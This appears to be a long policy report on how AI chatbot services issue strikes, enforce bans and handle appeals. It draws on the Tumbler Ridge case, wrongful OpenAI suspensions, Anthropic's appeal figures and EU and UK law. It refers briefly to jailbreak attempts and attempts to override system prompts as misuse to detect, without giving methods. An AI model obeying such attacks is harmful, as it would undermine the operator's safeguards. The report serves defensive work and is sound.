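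AI services could test how their responses to flagged messages change users' behaviour more easily than Facebook could. Randomly leaving harmful comments online would expose other people to them, which is one reason Horta Ribeiro and colleagues avoided an experiment. An AI service can block every flagged message and randomise only what follows, such as whether the user gets a plain refusal, a warning or a one-hour pause, so nobody receives a harmful answer because of the test. Staff would need to read a sample of each group's unflagged messages as well as count its flags, because users who are flagged less often may have learned to evade detection. A small service might wait a long time for a clear result. GOV.UK Chat's two pilots, for example, recorded only 508 jailbreak attempts in total.

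### Warnings, weights and human review

Large platforms usually start with a warning. According to *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), both YouTube and Facebook do this. YouTube then restricts posting temporarily after each strike and removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days. Facebook limits particular features from the second strike to the sixth, then blocks posting for increasingly long periods. OpenAI also distinguishes warnings from suspensions and closures, and lets users ask for a review of any of them, according to its help pages.

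A useful warning identifies the message and the rule it appears to break, and offers a way to do the legitimate version of the task. The Department for Education expects tools for learners to explain in age-appropriate language why they blocked something. A teacher who learns that the title "weapons of mass destruction" caused the block can add the subject and the pupils' age. If the service says only that the request is inappropriate, the teacher will probably send it again.

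Short pauses slow attackers without treating users as serious offenders, but they do not stop a patient attacker. If a detector misses 5% of attacks, someone who is paused after every three blocked attempts and keeps returning would have a 79% chance of success by the end of the tenth round. Pauses are mainly useful because they give staff time to investigate. An hourly message limit for all users has some of the same benefits. Oak already has fair use limits on Aila, and teachers can request a higher allowance.

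Some systems give different violations different weights. LibreChat, an open-source chat program, bans a user for two hours each time they accumulate another 20 points, according to its *Mod System* documentation. A login or message violation scores one point by default, while access by something other than a web browser scores 20, enough for an immediate ban. An operator could weight misuse in the same way, with several points for a request to make a weapon and none for a request to write a cover letter.

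However, weighting flags by severity alone would get history, computing and religious studies teachers banned fastest, because their false alarms fall in the most serious categories. Severity is a good reason for a person to review a flag sooner, but the length of the restriction should depend on how sure the service is that the user meant harm. For example, a request about nerve agents might go to staff within minutes without restricting the account, while five clear attempts to override the system prompt could justify an automatic one-hour pause even though none was dangerous.

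Human review matters most before a long restriction. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) reports that a bug in the messaging platform's automated moderation led it to ban more than 8,000 accounts wrongly between May and July 2026. The software had mistaken harmless images such as spreadsheets and chessboards for harmful content, and the bans bypassed human review. A detector can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, but a moderator would probably have questioned the flags after seeing several chessboards.

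Review at this stage also takes little staff time. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms, but only 89 people would reach three strikes. Reading three flagged messages for each of them would take just over two hours at 30 seconds per message. Staff would also need to read the surrounding conversation, which takes longer, but even a small team could manage it. Mathspace reviews cases after the ban, so a wrongly banned student has to wait for a busy teacher to open an email. If the ban were instead a pause of a few hours, the student would regain access automatically unless someone confirmed the misuse.

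Reviewers have to trust the flags they receive. In *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, Yeo studied real conversations between students and chatbots on Singapore's national learning platform, labelled by 12 educators. Students looked for shortcuts, got distracted and tested boundaries, and conventional safety categories miss much of this behaviour. Yeo concludes that monitoring should put accuracy first to keep teachers' confidence. Teachers who receive many pointless alerts may read later ones less carefully and miss a student who needs help.

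For a lesson planner, the evidence supports a fairly mild rule. The service would record strikes only for apparent prompt attacks and clearly harmful requests, count repeats of the same message as one strike, and let strikes lapse after about a month. The first strike would trigger a specific warning, and a third within that month would pause the account for about an hour. A staff member would have to read the messages in context and confirm that the user was attacking the service before any restriction longer than a day. Heavy users would still get some false strikes, but they could not lose their accounts through detector errors alone.

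## Enforcing bans and correcting wrongful ones

A ban achieves little if the user can immediately return, and it does harm if the service has banned the wrong person. Measures that fix one of these problems tend to worsen the other, because the more firmly a service ties a ban to a person, the harder it is for someone wrongly banned to regain access.

### What a ban attaches to

A service cannot recognise a person directly, so it bans an identifier usually linked to them, such as an account or a payment card.

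| Ban attaches to | How easily the user can return | Cost to privacy | Who else it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Immediately | Almost none | Nobody |
| Account | Easily, if accounts are free | Low | Anyone sharing the account |
| Device | With some effort | The service has to recognise each device | Everyone who shares the device |
| Payment card | With some effort | Links use to a bank account | Relatives or colleagues who share the card |
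| Verified identity | With difficulty | High, for every user | Anyone without accepted documents |

These ratings are rough judgements. Nobody appears to have published how often banned users of AI services return under each kind of ban.

Device bans work poorly in schools and libraries. If five classes share a computer room, a ban on one machine also punishes the four other pupils who use it. A free service like Aila can't use payment cards to enforce bans, though paid services do. Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

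Requiring verified identity makes bans hardest to evade, but every user has to give up some privacy so that the service can recognise a few repeat offenders. OpenAI already requires some users to prove their identity or age. According to its help page, customers in Italy have 60 days to complete an age check, after which OpenAI disables their accounts until they do. For a chatbot about benefits or housing, a document check would probably exclude some of the people who most need the guidance. The operator or a contractor would also have to handle identity documents, which are valuable to thieves.

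A better option for a lesson-planning service is to accept accounts that schools issue to their staff. The school already knows who its teachers are, so the service gets a fairly stable identity for each user without checking passports. Tutors and supply teachers would need another way to register.

Services can also look for signs that a new account belongs to a banned user, but this has the same trouble with rare events as other kinds of detection. Suppose banned users open 1,000 of a service's next million accounts, and its matching software catches 90% of them but wrongly matches 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 900 returning users and about 9,990 innocent people, so only one match in twelve would be right. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, which studied 8,551 pairs of linked accounts on Wikipedia, reported an AUC of 0.85 for early detection.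 That is useful for deciding which accounts a moderator should look at, but far too weak for automatic bans.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an attacker shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police.

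After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its existing system for recognising banned users who open new accounts had missed her. OpenAI gave the account to the police. In the letter, O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened it or what she used it for, so readers cannot tell what might have changed if OpenAI had caught it sooner.

Banning the attacker was a separate decision from whether to tell the police. A ban helps stop someone from using the service for harm, but it does not make a dangerous person less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. Even if OpenAI had kept the attacker off ChatGPT completely, the police would not have known about her conversations.

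OpenAI had begun to change its rules on referrals before the letter. It had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and it no longer expected a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it would act. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. In the letter, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local support for users in distress, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds for violence.

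Looser criteria will presumably catch more real threats and also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting. A mistaken police visit does much more harm than a mistaken strike, and a missed attack does more harm still, but such attacks are very rare. OpenAI has not published how many referrals it makes or how many were justified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria catch enough real threats to justify the mistaken visits.

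The dispute has since moved to the courts. In early September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI's departure from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month, and by 19 November there were 41 suits (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If that is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and the failure was the later decision not to act on their advice. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

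One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

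OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages sealed. It has gone to court in British Columbia to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents, according to the commissioner's account in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until some of this material is released, nobody outside the company and the litigation can judge whether the June 2025 threshold was too high or the staff misapplied it.

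Few public services will face a case like this, but any could receive a threat. The operator should decide in advance who will read a threat, how quickly, and who has the authority to call the police. For a tool used in schools, the school's safeguarding lead will often be the first person to tell.

### How OpenAI describes its process

Two months after the letter, OpenAI described its enforcement more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Its automated systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. When these flag an account or conversation, trained staff examine it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

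If staff find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI uses structured criteria to investigate more deeply a small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and it tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

It makes sense to have cheap software examine everything first and people make the serious decisions. But OpenAI gives no figures for any stage, such as the share of flags that staff dismiss or how long a review takes. It also does not explain how it establishes that two accounts belong to the same person, which matters to anyone who loses an account because of somebody else's behaviour.

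One such complaint appeared on Reddit on 7 November 2026, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026). A subscriber to ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan wrote that OpenAI had closed their account because of an alleged link to one it had closed earlier. The user denied ever having another account, appealed, and was refused about an hour later. The user may be wrong or lying. But it is very hard to prove that one has never owned a particular account, so an operator that bans people by association should tell them what the link is, at least in general terms. For example, if the operator says that the same card paid for both accounts, a parent whose card was used can explain why, while someone evading a ban learns little they didn't already know.

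### Wrongful suspensions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. It wrote on its status page that "an issue" had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but did not give the cause or the number of accounts there. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and acknowledged the wrongful suspensions just under two hours later. At 16:09 it declared that everything had recovered, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, nearly 17 hours after the incident began.

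Most users who didn't appeal presumably got their accounts back within a day, but some who appealed promptly may not have. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user who received a ban email on 5 June reports that an automated reply had already rejected their appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company had deactivated some accounts incorrectly and asked the user to open a ticket.

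In another complaint on the forum, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) describes appealing within hours and receiving an automatic refusal. Support then said it could not reopen a final decision, even for someone whose appeal "was reviewed before a broader fix was in place". According to a later reply, OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and had reviewed the case manually, so it may have been an ordinary ban. Either way, the rule support described is a bad one, because an appeal decided before anyone knows about a fault relies on the same faulty information as the ban. After an error like this, the operator should reopen every appeal it decided while the fault lasted, without waiting for users to ask.

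More complaints of sudden bans spread in early November. 机器之心 reported that resold or shared accounts were among the most affected, along with some users who insisted they had broken no rules. OpenAI had given no general explanation by 8 November, and the theories in circulation were guesses. The same report mentions an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), then restored the account after 11 days and apologised. Detectors tend to wrongly flag users like this, and a person who understood the work should have been able to settle the case much sooner.

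A ban can also cut users off from material unrelated to misuse. In online posts reported by 凤凰网科技, banned users complained that they could no longer access notes, diaries and work files kept in ChatGPT. A teacher banned from a lesson planner could similarly lose a term's lessons. The service can let banned users download what they have made, with any harmful material removed, since this doesn't let them use the model again.

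### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals every six months. OpenAI and Google appear to publish nothing comparable for their chatbots. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later editions of Anthropic's transparency page. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that repeats Anthropic's figures.

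| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have begun banning faster and less accurately, become more generous with appeals, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as being in an unsupported country. The categories may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described bans only for breaking its usage policy, while the current page also includes bans for breaking its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

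These percentages don't measure how often bans were wrongful, because users appealed only about 3% to 5% of bans. If everyone who didn't appeal in early 2026 deserved their ban, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of the total. If those who didn't appeal were wronged as often as those who did, the figure is about 1.2 million. The true number is probably closer to 42,000, because people who feel wronged often appeal and people who run thousands of fake accounts rarely do. But some innocent users will have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

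An operator can measure its rate of wrongful bans by taking a random sample of all bans, whether or not anyone appealed, and having staff decide each case again without knowing the original reasoning. If they disagreed with 20 bans out of 1,000, the true rate would be between about 1.2% and 3.1%. This takes a few days' work, and no AI company appears to have published such a result.

The volume of appeals also explains why providers are tempted to automate them. In early 2026, Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 23 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A lesson-planning service that bans a few dozen people a year can't justify automating appeals by their volume.

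### The law on strikes and bans

The European Union has a law specifically on suspending repeat offenders, but it covers few chatbots. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content" and then suspend them for a reasonable period. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. Conversations with a chatbot are not normally public, and most misuse of an AI lesson planner, such as a prompt attack or a request for a cover letter, is not illegal. The article also exempts most small companies.

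Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first chatbot to receive that status. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. The designation brings the Act's heaviest duties, but Article 23 still does not apply to ChatGPT because it covers platforms and not search engines. Article 14 covers both. It requires services to explain in their terms how they restrict what users provide, and to enforce those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately.

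Some chatbots have features that may count as a platform. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that parts of Claude.ai fall under the Act, though the overview does not list those parts.

Article 23 is still a useful model for operators outside its scope. Before suspending anyone, a platform has to consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user has provided, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Most strike rules ignore the share. A good detector might flag three messages in 1,000 by accident, but three flags in five messages are hard to explain innocently. Rules that considered the share would treat heavy users much more fairly.

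Data protection law applies more widely, covering nearly any service that keeps a record on its users. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats strikes as personal information. ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* explains that profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's behaviour, can result in a strike system that bans users after a set number of violations. The operator has to show that such profiling is necessary and proportionate, and be open about it. The guidance is mainly about social platforms, but its reasoning also applies to a chatbot that scores its users.

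In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve every ban the strike counter proposes. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so operators should check the current text.

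Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to the ICO, all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Software may now make significant decisions in most circumstances, provided that the operator tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

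The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, including health information. They might cover automatically banning a student for mentioning self-harm, which is another reason to leave that student's account open. The ICO also warns that the extra protection for criminal offence data can cover suspicions, so a strike labelled "attempted to obtain a weapon" may need more careful handling than one labelled "off-topic".

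Whether a ban is significant enough to trigger these rules depends on what the person loses. An hour's pause on a lesson planner almost certainly isn't, but losing a paid account that holds a freelancer's client work might be. An operator can meet most of these requirements without deciding whether a ban is significant enough if it has a person read the messages before any long restriction and offers a real appeal afterwards.

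### When the service is public

A person banned from a commercial chatbot can use another one, but there is only one official government chatbot. A public body also has to treat people fairly, even when the service is free, and its decisions can be challenged in court as acts of government, unlike most decisions by private companies.

GOV.UK Chat's published documents contain little about enforcing bans or correcting wrongful ones. In October 2025, when the tool was still being tested with at most 2,000 users, the Government Digital Service wrote under the appeals and review heading of its transparency record that "no decisions are made or assisted by the tool". That is true of the decisions the form was probably meant to cover, because the chatbot does not decide anyone's benefits or tax. But the same record describes an administration system that staff use "to highlight any malicious usage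 by users". If staff then block someone, they are making a decision about a member of the public, and the record gives no way to contest it.

The chatbot's terms from the same month do not mention blocking either, although the Government Digital Service says the GOV.UK app's general terms also apply. The Government Digital Service may never have blocked anyone. If it intends to, users should be able to find out what leads to a block, how long it lasts and whom to ask for a review.

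The service has what it would need to enforce a ban. Users sign in with One Login, and the software uses a code linked to that sign-in to group each person's conversations. The Government Digital Service keeps these conversations for 12 months, even if the user clears the history on their phone. One stated purpose is to detect, prevent and investigate dangerous or malicious use.

Twelve months is long for that purpose alone. If strikes lapse after a month, staff need the flagged messages for that month and the length of any appeal, not a year of everyone's questions about divorce, debt and immigration. The service also uses the data to monitor quality and improve answers, which may justify keeping more. But it could store a small, separate enforcement record for flagged users and remove the link to a person from everything else much earlier.

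A service that deletes everything about a banned user cannot recognise them again, so services usually keep only a scrambled form of the account identifier, the reason for the ban and its end date. This record is still personal data, so the service should delete it when the ban ends.

The privacy notice also gives users' consent as the legal basis for processing their data, so someone who had attacked the service could in principle withdraw consent and ask for the evidence to be erased. The department would probably need a different basis for its enforcement records, such as its public task, which it already relies on for personal data in published guidance. Users can also ask for a copy of their data, dispute its accuracy and complain to the ICO. These rights would help someone who was wrongly blocked, but more slowly than an appeal would.

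Limiting what a block covers is especially important with One Login because people use the same sign-in for other government services. Blocking the sign-in itself could stop someone from reaching those too. If only the chatbot were blocked, they could still use GOV.UK's search and the guidance pages the chatbot takes its answers from.
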